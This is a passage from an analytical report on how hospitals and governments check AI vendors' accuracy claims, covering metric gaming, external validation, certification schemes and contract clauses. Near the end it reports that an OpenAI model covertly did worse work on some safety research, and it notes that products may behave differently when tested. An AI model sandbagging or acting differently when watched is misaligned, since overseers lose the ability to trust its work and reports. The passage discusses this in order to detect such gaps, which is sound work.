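How hard it is to reach 80% depends on the claim. If the scribe actually misses an allergy in 1% of consultations, a check of 50 consultations has about a 40% chance of including at least one omission, and a check of 161 has an 80% chance. At the $50 per note assumed earlier, checking 161 would cost Fernhill about $8,000, which is cheap for a contract worth $900,000 a year. But the hospital also has to act on what it finds and recover the full $500,000, which depends on the contract terms.

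If the vendor had claimed only "high accuracy", no number of omissions would clearly prove the claim wrong, so p would be close to zero and the vendor would risk almost nothing by exaggerating. Requiring a number and its definition therefore gives the vendor more reason to be honest, even before the buyer tests anything.

The threat of a penalty will have little effect on a vendor that has never counted omissions and sincerely believes its own brochure.

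### Four forms of gaming

Vendors rarely need to lie outright. They can make a product look better than it is in at least four other ways, sometimes without intending to mislead anyone:

- Leaving things out: reporting the results that help to sell the product and omitting the others.
- A flattering metric: reporting a true figure whose definition hides the errors that matter to the buyer.
- Results that do not travel: reporting results from patients, places or definitions unlike the buyer's.
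- Tuning to the test: raising the score by more than the product has improved.

Many of the FactSheets leave questions unanswered. Assuming the worst about a blank answer, as Leapfrog did, works well if one bidder in seven leaves the question blank. When 21 of 39 vendors do, a buyer that rejects them all loses over half of its choices, and a blank is no longer a sign that a product is unusually bad, because many of those vendors may not have measured anything. A hospital could still announce in its specification that a missing figure disqualifies a bid, which gives vendors time to produce one.

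### A hospital summary with almost no hallucinations

How a vendor defines a measure can greatly change the figure it reports. Suppose Fernhill plays its 500 recorded consultations to a scribe. Patients mention an allergy in 100 of them, and the scribe leaves out ten of these allergies. The vendor could correctly report that the scribe omits 10% of stated allergies, or that 2% of its notes omit one. If each note contains 40 facts and only the missing allergies count as errors, the vendor could also correctly report that the scribe gets 99.95% of facts right, because 10 of 20,000 are missing.

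Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were using the product. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its accuracy correctly. The two sides settled in September 2024, so no court ruled on whether the figures were accurate.

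According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to explain what any advertised measure of its output means and how it was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and about uses that could cause harm. The company told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end the agreement after as little as one year.

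A hospital could hardly have used the advertised rate without a definition of "severe". Physicians at Davis judged that 5.3% of their AI scribe's drafts contained an error that risked serious harm. That is over 5,000 times the rate Pieces advertised, but the products, tasks and definitions differ, so the comparison does not show that Pieces was wrong. Pieces said that the industry lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk.

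A rate that low is also very hard to confirm. By the rule of three, a hospital would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At 20 minutes each, that is 100,000 hours of work. Casting doubt on the claim is much easier. If the claim were true, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would have less than a 1% chance of finding even one severe hallucination, so finding one would be strong evidence against it. Buyers with little time could therefore start by checking the most impressive numbers in a tender, because a small sample can expose a large exaggeration.

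Pieces paid no penalty. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). If a vendor stood to gain $400,000 by exaggerating and had a 10% chance of being caught, it would take 400 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to wipe out the expected profit. Bad publicity might cost a company more than the penalties, but it is hard to know how much Pieces lost this way. It had announced $25 million in new funding about a week before the settlement, some of it from hospital groups.

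### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that most large US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

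Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan carried out an external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place not involved in building it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis.

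Most of the gap came from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It also dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded any score that came after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use by then. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A hospital could therefore have read an accurate figure and still bought a model that did little for its patients.

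Epic released a second version in November 2022. It adopted an international clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals retrain the model on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by outside researchers |
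|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021 |
| Second | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems in 2026 |

This time Epic's figures held up, and the new version outperformed the old one on the same patients at all four sites. The critical studies may have pushed Epic to improve both its model and its testing, but the sequence of events does not prove it. There is also little sign that customers forced the change by leaving. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 on the second.

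The alert score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still varied by hospital. It was 14 at Michigan and 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so these results may not apply to a hospital that skips that step. The AUC also leaves out some patients, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test.

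Even with the same patients and the same definition of sepsis, the choice of metric can change how well a model appears to perform. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, which used the second version without retraining it. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers scored it once per stay, the usual method, and 0.62 when they scored its predictions hour by hour.

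The usual method makes the model look better because it takes only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis begins. False alarms for that patient on the previous three days don't count. Patients who never develop sepsis also tend to go home quickly, which leaves less time for false alarms. Nurses, however, have to respond to each alert. There were about six false alerts for every true one when measured per stay, and 24 when measured per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as how far ahead to look. A hospital should probably ask for both figures, and certainly for the number of alerts its staff would have to handle each day.

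### Tuning to a leaderboard

Developers of language models compete on public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by which answers people prefer. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, and the version Meta released for public download ranked much lower when the site tested it.

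*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let developers do this and publish only the score they liked best. The highest of 27 scores is partly luck, so it overstates how good the winning version is, even though trying many versions is a sensible way to build a better model.

The same thing could happen with Fernhill's test. Suppose a vendor has ten versions of its scribe, each of which omits an allergy in 2% of consultations. On 500 recordings, each version would omit ten allergies on average, but some would omit more and others fewer by chance. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten would omit only five or six. The vendor could then report a rate of about 1%, half the true rate. Fernhill can prevent this by making the vendor name one version in advance and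 allowing only one attempt.

A vendor that has the recordings can also adjust the scribe's instructions until it handles those 500 conversations correctly, which may do little for the next 500. With language models this can happen by accident, because the training data may include the test questions and answers. None of the 13 developers in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard of how much AI companies disclose, adequately reports how much the training data and the test overlap. New recordings would avoid the problem, but a hospital that renews the test every year has to pay for them each time.

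### What nobody measures

A vendor can also neglect safety while telling the truth. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an economics paper about jobs with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and rewards it strongly, workers take time from the others. A teacher paid by exam results may spend less time on anything that isn't on the exam.

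Suppose a scribe vendor has ten months of an engineer's time to spend on safety. A month spent reducing omitted allergies brings in $40,000 of extra sales because hospitals test for omissions, while a month spent reducing wrong drug doses brings in $5,000 because few hospitals test for them. The vendor will work on allergies until another month would bring in less than $5,000, even if wrong doses injure more patients. It can do this without faking any test results, since it is improving what its customers asked it to improve.

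Improving the measured result sometimes makes another worse. Telling the scribe to record anything that might be an allergy should reduce omissions, but it could also lead the scribe to record allergies the patient doesn't have. For this reason, Fernhill's clause tests for invented examination findings as well as omissions, though it doesn't cover invented allergies or wrong doses.

Fernhill could have its reviewers look for any error in a random sample of complete notes, so that the vendor could not predict which mistakes would count. This would require more judgement, and Fox and colleagues found that the share of notes with a failure depended heavily on the reviewers' standard. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes reward the measurable task less strongly. A hospital might therefore set a pass mark for allergies but pay no bonus for further improvement, which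 leaves the vendor some reason to work on other things.

### England's register of AI scribes

NHS England opened a national register of AI scribes on 16 January 2026, listing 19 suppliers, and by 8 October it listed 30. *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (NHS England, 2026) urges NHS organisations to use the register and says scribes could save clinicians up to two or three minutes per consultation. The register closely resembles the shared file of vendors' evidence that the workshop on NHS frameworks proposed, and it shows how much such a file can do without tests.

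NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), the notice inviting suppliers to apply, sets out what they must send. The list includes:

- a completed DTAC form with its supporting documents
- proof of registration as a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class, and of monitoring after sale
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, which can be a case study
- a document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias
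- a video of up to three minutes for each feature
- a signed declaration about what the product can do.

A procurement team reviews each application within two weeks, checking that it is complete and giving feedback on the videos. Suppliers that fall short can apply again. The notice describes no test of the scribes, and each supplier chooses which consultation to show in its video. A scribe that often omits allergies could therefore join the register if its paperwork was complete.

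NHS England openly labels its supplier register "self-certified" and leaves all assurance and decisions to local organisations, according to its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* page. But a busy hospital might treat a place on a national list as approval. Hospitals are also under pressure to buy, since national planning guidance directs them to introduce scribes "at pace", according to NHS England.

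The register has some advantages over collecting the same documents separately. Every supplier has to write something about accuracy, and a senior officer has to sign for the product's performance. If a scribe performs badly, a hospital has a specific statement to compare it with. NHS England also says the register will help monitor how scribes work in practice. If hospitals reported the errors they found to the same team, the chance of detecting problems with a supplier's product would depend on checks by 30 or 40 hospitals instead of one.

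Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, called the register a "tactical response" to the use of scribes in the NHS. Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* reports that the register will add safety governance and performance monitoring criteria specific to AI and language models. Their effect on vendors' honesty will depend largely on whether they require a defined error rate and whether anyone checks it.

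### What model developers disclose

Scribe vendors can pass on only what their model developers tell them, and developers have recently been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

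Part of the fall may come from the researchers rewriting the indicators for 2025 and adding companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

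Most developers publish many evaluations of their models' abilities and risks. These are of limited use to outsiders because the companies often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. The pattern is much like that of the FactSheets, though these companies are far larger.

The results for developers that sell mainly to other businesses are more promising for purchasing requirements. These developers include the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. On the indicators for how a company builds its model, the four developers in this group earned about five times as many points as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, and a developer that depends on them has a reason to answer.

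Four companies is a small sample, however, and the fourth, Amazon, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and they see little sign of pressure across the industry. For several topics, they do not expect market forces to bring improvement. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so a good score partly reflects the effort a company put into its answers. A developer can also score well by being candid about a model that behaves badly.

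Still, companies can be persuaded to disclose more if asked. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, each published new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. The request was voluntary and came from academics who weren't customers, so a large customer might get more. The drop in 2025 suggests that a customer would also have to keep asking.

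### Radiology's published evidence

Disclosure has improved more steadily in radiology. In 2020, researchers found peer-reviewed studies for 36 of 100 AI products certified for sale in Europe. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, repeated the exercise with 173 products on the market in 2023 and found at least one study for 66% of them. The share with evidence on more than accuracy, such as effects on doctors' decisions or patients' health, rose from 18% to 31%.

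Hospital buyers may have contributed by asking for studies. But stricter European rules for medical devices also began to apply in 2021, and there had been three more years to study older products, so the figures cannot show how much buyers contributed.

Published studies are better evidence than a FactSheet because they normally define their measures and describe their patients. A hospital can see whether those patients resemble its own, and other researchers can try to repeat the result, so a vendor that exaggerates is more likely to be caught. But most of the studies were about accuracy, and fewer than half were independent of the vendor. The independent share had fallen slightly since 2020, even as the number of studies grew.

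## Independent tests and certificates

A buyer that doubts a vendor's figures can ask an outsider to check them. The outsider can test the product and count its errors, or inspect the vendor's records and procedures and issue a certificate. Either should raise the chance of catching a vendor that exaggerates, but there are limits to what even an honest and competent tester can prove.

### How much a clean test proves

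Suppose a scribe makes an error in a fraction *p* of its notes, and the errors are independent. The chance that *n* notes contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result has a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3, which gives the 3/*n* rule.

The same formula gives the required size of a test. The costs below are again based on a clinician taking 20 minutes, at a cost of $50, to check each note.

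| Error rate to rule out | Notes to check, all correct | Clinicians' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 hours | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 hours | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 hours | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 hours | $15 million |

The last row is the rate that Pieces advertised for severe hallucinations. To confirm that rate for a scribe, Fernhill would have to check nine months of its notes, which would cost nearly 17 times the product's yearly price. If the reviewers found a single error, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the test would need about 474,000 notes in total.

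These figures also assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the bound doubles.

A test that allows no errors can also fail good products. Suppose hospitals ask for 3,000 error-free notes as proof of an error rate below 1 in 1,000. A scribe that errs once in 2,000 notes has half that error rate, but only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it could err no more than once in about 28,500 notes. A larger test that tolerates a few errors would be fairer to the vendor but would cost the hospitals more.

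A hospital acting alone can afford to test only for common errors. Fernhill could rule out an error rate above 1 in 100 for less than 2% of the yearly cost of its contract. This test would exclude a very bad scribe, but one that passed could still produce up to 4,000 faulty notes a year.

The choice of recordings matters as much as their number. If patients mention an allergy in 100 of Fernhill's 500 recordings, a scribe that omits none of them could still miss up to 3% of stated allergies. If patients mentioned an allergy in all 500, the same result would lower that limit to 0.6%, and the test would take clinicians the same amount of time.

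Hospitals can rule out lower error rates by pooling their tests. If fourteen hospitals each paid $15,000 to check 300 notes and found no errors in the combined 4,200, they could rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,400. A hundred hospitals would have to check 3,000 notes each to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, so even a large group will struggle to confirm claims about very rare errors.

Pooling works only if the hospitals test the same version and score it the same way. They should also keep each hospital's results separate, because a pooled rate can hide a problem at one hospital. If the scribe made errors in 1 in 50 notes at a hospital where many patients have a strong regional accent, and in none elsewhere, the pooled rate would be only 1 in 700.

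Hospitals can also pool reports of errors they find in ordinary use. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can reveal a pattern of errors that no single hospital would recognise. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed or how many notes were correct.

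### American defence suppliers

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has tried both self-attestation and outside assessment to check its suppliers' cybersecurity. Since 2017 it has required contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive government information) to follow a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standard includes staff training, two-factor authentication and monitoring for risks. For eight years the department largely relied on contractors' own statements that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research centre.

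Auditors found that many Department of Defense (DoD) contractors did not meet cybersecurity requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019), a law firm's summary of an audit by the department's inspector general, lists weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication among the common failings. The inspector general did not use a statistical sample, so the audit gives no failure rate for the whole industry. CSIS reports that in 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) warned that such problems could stay undetected because a new assessment rule did not apply to existing contracts.

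The False Claims Act already let the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly made a false claim for payment. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle one such case. The company had given itself a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a trade newsletter from Pacific CMMC Intelligence, puts the government's cybersecurity settlements under the Act at $52 million in one fiscal year.

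A large penalty deters a company only if the company expects someone to check. JD Supra reports five inspector general audits of contractors' protection of this information between 2018 and 2023, and support for five Justice Department investigations. With so few checks, a contractor could reasonably expect an inflated score to go undetected.

Some contractors may also have believed their own scores. The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits the programme's outside assessors, had to meet the same standard as the contractors. The Cyber AB (2026) admits that its self-assessments lacked rigour, and that a practice assessment and then a government one were more thorough. It adds that IT staff who report a weakness to their bosses may seem to be confessing to poor work. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in promoting outside assessment, although its admission also reflects poorly on itself.

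The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), announcing a first version in 2019 and finishing a simpler one in 2024. Level 1 covers basic precautions. Level 2 applies to contractors that handle the sensitive information. Level 3 applies to contractors on high-priority programmes, and government assessors would examine them. At Level 2, outside assessors read a company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. A certificate generally lasts three years.

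Phase I began in November 2025 and let contractors assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many Level 2 contractors to pass an outside assessment before they could compete for contracts.

### What outside assessment cost

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first CMMC Level 2 assessment, with about $31,000 going to the assessors and the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of CMMC at up to $594,000. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, describes that figure as the cost of third-party certification. But CSIS points out that critics often confuse the price of an assessment with the larger cost of fixing the weaknesses it finds, which contractors were supposed to have fixed years earlier.

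Even the smaller cost is significant for a small supplier. Spread over a three-year certificate, $102,000 is $34,000 a year, so a company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit would need $340,000 a year in defence sales to cover it. If the certificate cost $594,000, the company would need almost $2 million a year. A company seeking its first defence contract would need this money before it could bid, which favours existing suppliers.

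Large contractors added to the burden by requiring Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not involve the sensitive information. They were unsure what they might have to share later, so a strict rule was safer for them.

Some of the work also did little to improve security. The Cyber AB says it wrote risk assessments to match the keywords assessors wanted, and that much of the paperwork was out of proportion to its value. It says the largest benefit came from multifactor authentication, which an assessor can check by trying to log in.

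### The Pentagon suspends the requirement

On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the Pentagon suspended Phase II. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War's announcement, attributes the decision to prohibitive costs that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that a companion memo required contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts.

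The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) also said that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. There were 633 certified assessors at the end of 2025. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, had called on the Pentagon to deal with outside factors that could impede the programme. By August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 1,100 assessors and about 2,000 certified contractors.

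Yet ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck*, from a company that sells compliance services, says that assessors completed 125 certifications in one February when they had capacity for 1,496, and blames contractors that were not ready. Both accounts could be true if most contractors put off the assessment until the deadline, which would leave assessors idle in February and overwhelmed in November.

The assessors need checking as well. A 2025 inspector general audit found that the Pentagon had authorised assessment firms without properly confirming that they met all the requirements (Shaw, *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*).

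The Pentagon asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies that would have paid for the assessments had good reason to support it. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the programme should rely less on assessments at a single point in time. In late October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-running problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

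The audits are strong evidence that self-attestation failed. The evidence that outside assessment works is weaker, because a count of certificates does not show whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins. The suspension also bears on the argument's fifth premise, that buyers will refuse a product that fails. Few buyers are as powerful as the Pentagon, but it needed its suppliers, and CSIS thinks enforcing Phase II might have required many waivers to keep purchases going. A hospital whose doctors already depend on a scribe could be in a similar position.

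### Who chooses the auditor

A contractor that wants a CMMC certificate chooses and pays an assessment firm from a marketplace, which the Cyber AB presents as an efficient private arrangement. An assessor that denies certificates may lose clients, and a field experiment in India suggests that this incentive can make audits unreliable.

Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at some of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay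 their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, this is the best evidence available that honest checks can change companies' behavior as well as their paperwork.

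The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Central payment without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas a scribe vendor risks only lost sales and any contractual penalties. Instruments can measure smoke more consistently than reviewers can judge clinical notes.

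The fourteen hospitals could still copy most of the design by requiring each bidding vendor to pay a fixed fee into a common fund, choosing a testing team by lot, and having a second team re-score a fifth of the notes. At $50 a note, a test of 500 recordings would cost $25,000 and the re-scoring another $5,000. The vendor would pay for the test, as it does for a certificate, but it could not choose a more lenient tester.

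### What the certificates examine

Several bodies now offer certificates or accreditation for AI. They differ in whom they assess, and most examine how an organisation manages AI without measuring what a particular system does.

| Scheme | Who is assessed | What the assessors examine | Does it test the AI's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI | Policies, risk and impact assessments, responsibilities, internal audits | No |
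| AIUC-1 | The company behind an AI agent, and the agent | Safeguards and procedures, plus technical tests | Yes |
| URAC | Health care companies and organisations | AI governance | Not as its main purpose |
| Joint Commission | Hospitals and other care providers | Data management, bias reduction, monitoring, training | No, it looks at whether the provider does so |
| American College of Radiology | Radiology facilities | AI governance, deployment and monitoring | No, it looks at how the facility does so |

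ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to identify the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them and review its own performance. Auditors check that the organisation does this, but the standard sets no limit on the AI's errors. The certificate also has a stated scope, which may leave out the product on offer, so a buyer should read the scope first.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what Fernhill needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, designed it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Testers try to make the agent invent answers, produce harmful output or misuse the software tools it controls. The certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat the tests at least every three months, which suits a product whose model may change at any time.

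The link with insurance could also help, because an insurer loses money when an agent it covers behaves badly and so has a reason to want strict tests. But a company that sells certificates also wants customers, which could push it towards easier tests. Even a strict AIUC-1 test might not cover the errors that worry a particular hospital. Fernhill would have to ask whether the testers had used recorded consultations, how many, and whether they had counted omitted allergies as errors.

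URAC, an American health care accreditor, made its first three AI awards in August 2026, to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) describes the awards as setting standards for responsible AI governance. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), an account of going through the process, also describes it as a review of governance in health care workflows and decisions. A well-governed company probably tests its products, but a buyer would still need to see the results.

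The remaining two schemes assess buyers. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced its certification in June 2026. To earn it, organisations must show that they manage data well, reduce risk and bias, monitor and evaluate safety, and train their staff, according to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026). *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a New Jersey health system received the first certificate in August.

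On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) calls it the first of its kind anywhere. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that it will start with ten pilot sites in 2027.

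Fernhill cannot demand either of these from a scribe vendor, because vendors don't treat patients. It could apply for the Joint Commission's certificate itself, and preparing for it might help. Many of the English trusts that bought chest X-ray software could not measure how it performed. A hospital seeking the certificate would have to set up monitoring to show assessors, so vendors might have customers that notice when a product gets worse. The schemes are too new for anyone to know whether this happens.

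Some large companies already ask their suppliers for certificates. Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme sets conditions for companies that handle Microsoft's data. The conditions include requirements for AI, and Microsoft asks some suppliers of AI systems for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Such a requirement gives a vendor a strong reason to get certified, but not to change its product.

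A process certificate can still be useful, because a vendor with no procedure for handling complaints or tracking model updates will probably be slow to fix a fault, and a test of 500 recordings would not reveal this. Fernhill could reasonably ask for both ISO/IEC 42001 certification and a behavioural test. Accepting the certificate in place of the test would be a mistake, but a tempting one, because the vendor pays for the certificate and the hospital has to organise the test.

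### Failures that no tester looks for

Testers can only create the conditions they think of. They might write consultations with background noise, strong accents and patients who change their minds, but not think of a mother who brings two children, one of them allergic to penicillin, and talks about both at once. If the scribe puts the allergy in the wrong child's note, a test without such a family won't show it.

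Suppose a situation like this comes up once in 2,000 consultations, and the scribe gets it wrong half the time. Fernhill would have about 200 such consultations a year, resulting in about 100 dangerous notes. A random sample of 500 real consultations would have a 78% chance of containing no such consultations. The fourteen hospitals' 4,200 notes would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the errors, if the hospitals drew the notes at random from real use. Even a million scripted recordings would not reveal the error if none of the scripts included the situation.

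Random samples from ordinary use find problems that designed tests miss. Designed tests are better at catching known but rare dangers, such as a patient who mentions a severe allergy only in passing. A buyer with enough money should use both.

A product may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls up. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. A scribe vendor could similarly give testers a more careful version than its customers get. Testers can make this harder by using an ordinary customer's account and not announcing when they will test.

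With AI, the difference need not come from the vendor. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research. A tester could look for such a gap by giving a model tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, but would probably think to do this only if they already suspected that the purpose mattered. Hospital staff are more likely to come across such a failure by accident, when a note doesn't match what they remember of the patient.

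## Contract terms that apply after the sale

A test result describes only the version tested. The argument's fourth premise is that a safety condition still applies when the model changes. A hospital can rarely prevent such a change, so a lot depends on what its contract allows it to learn, test and refuse afterwards.

### How a scribe changes under the same name

Model developers often sell access to a fixed version of a model, with a date in its name, and to a general name that points to the newest version. A vendor that uses the general name can get a new model without doing anything. The vendor can also edit its instructions to the model, change its speech-recognition software, or send routine consultations to a cheaper model, and the product keeps the same name through all of these changes.

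Any of these changes can make an earlier test irrelevant. Suppose Fernhill's scribe passes the test while writing full-length notes, and a busy clinic then turns on a setting that limits each note to 150 words. The model is the same, but it now has to leave things out, and it may omit an allergy that the patient mentioned in passing.

Fernhill could not test every combination. Two models, four note lengths, ten templates and three languages make 240 configurations, and testing them all at $25,000 each would cost $6 million. The hospital would have to test the configurations its clinicians use most and either lock the others or accept that it knows little about them.

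Requiring a fixed model version only postpones the problem, because developers retire old models. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended a newer model. A scribe vendor whose product used the old version would have had 61 days to move every hospital to another model.

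### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many US federal agencies use, has written a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that deals with some of these changes. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing ones. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

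The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause would probably cover a federal hospital that bought an AI scribe through GSA. Because Fernhill is private, it could only copy the clause into its own contracts.

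Contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases bias or makes its output less accurate. Zava reports that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found. The requirement applies even if the model keeps its name.

The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, which may be long after the change reaches users. Fernhill produces about 7,700 notes a week. Suppose an update raises the share of notes that omit an allergy from 0.2% to 2%, and the vendor takes five weeks to notice and another seven days to report it. By then the hospital would have about 830 extra notes with a missing allergy, although the vendor would have met its deadline. If the vendor never measured omissions, it might never have to report the change.

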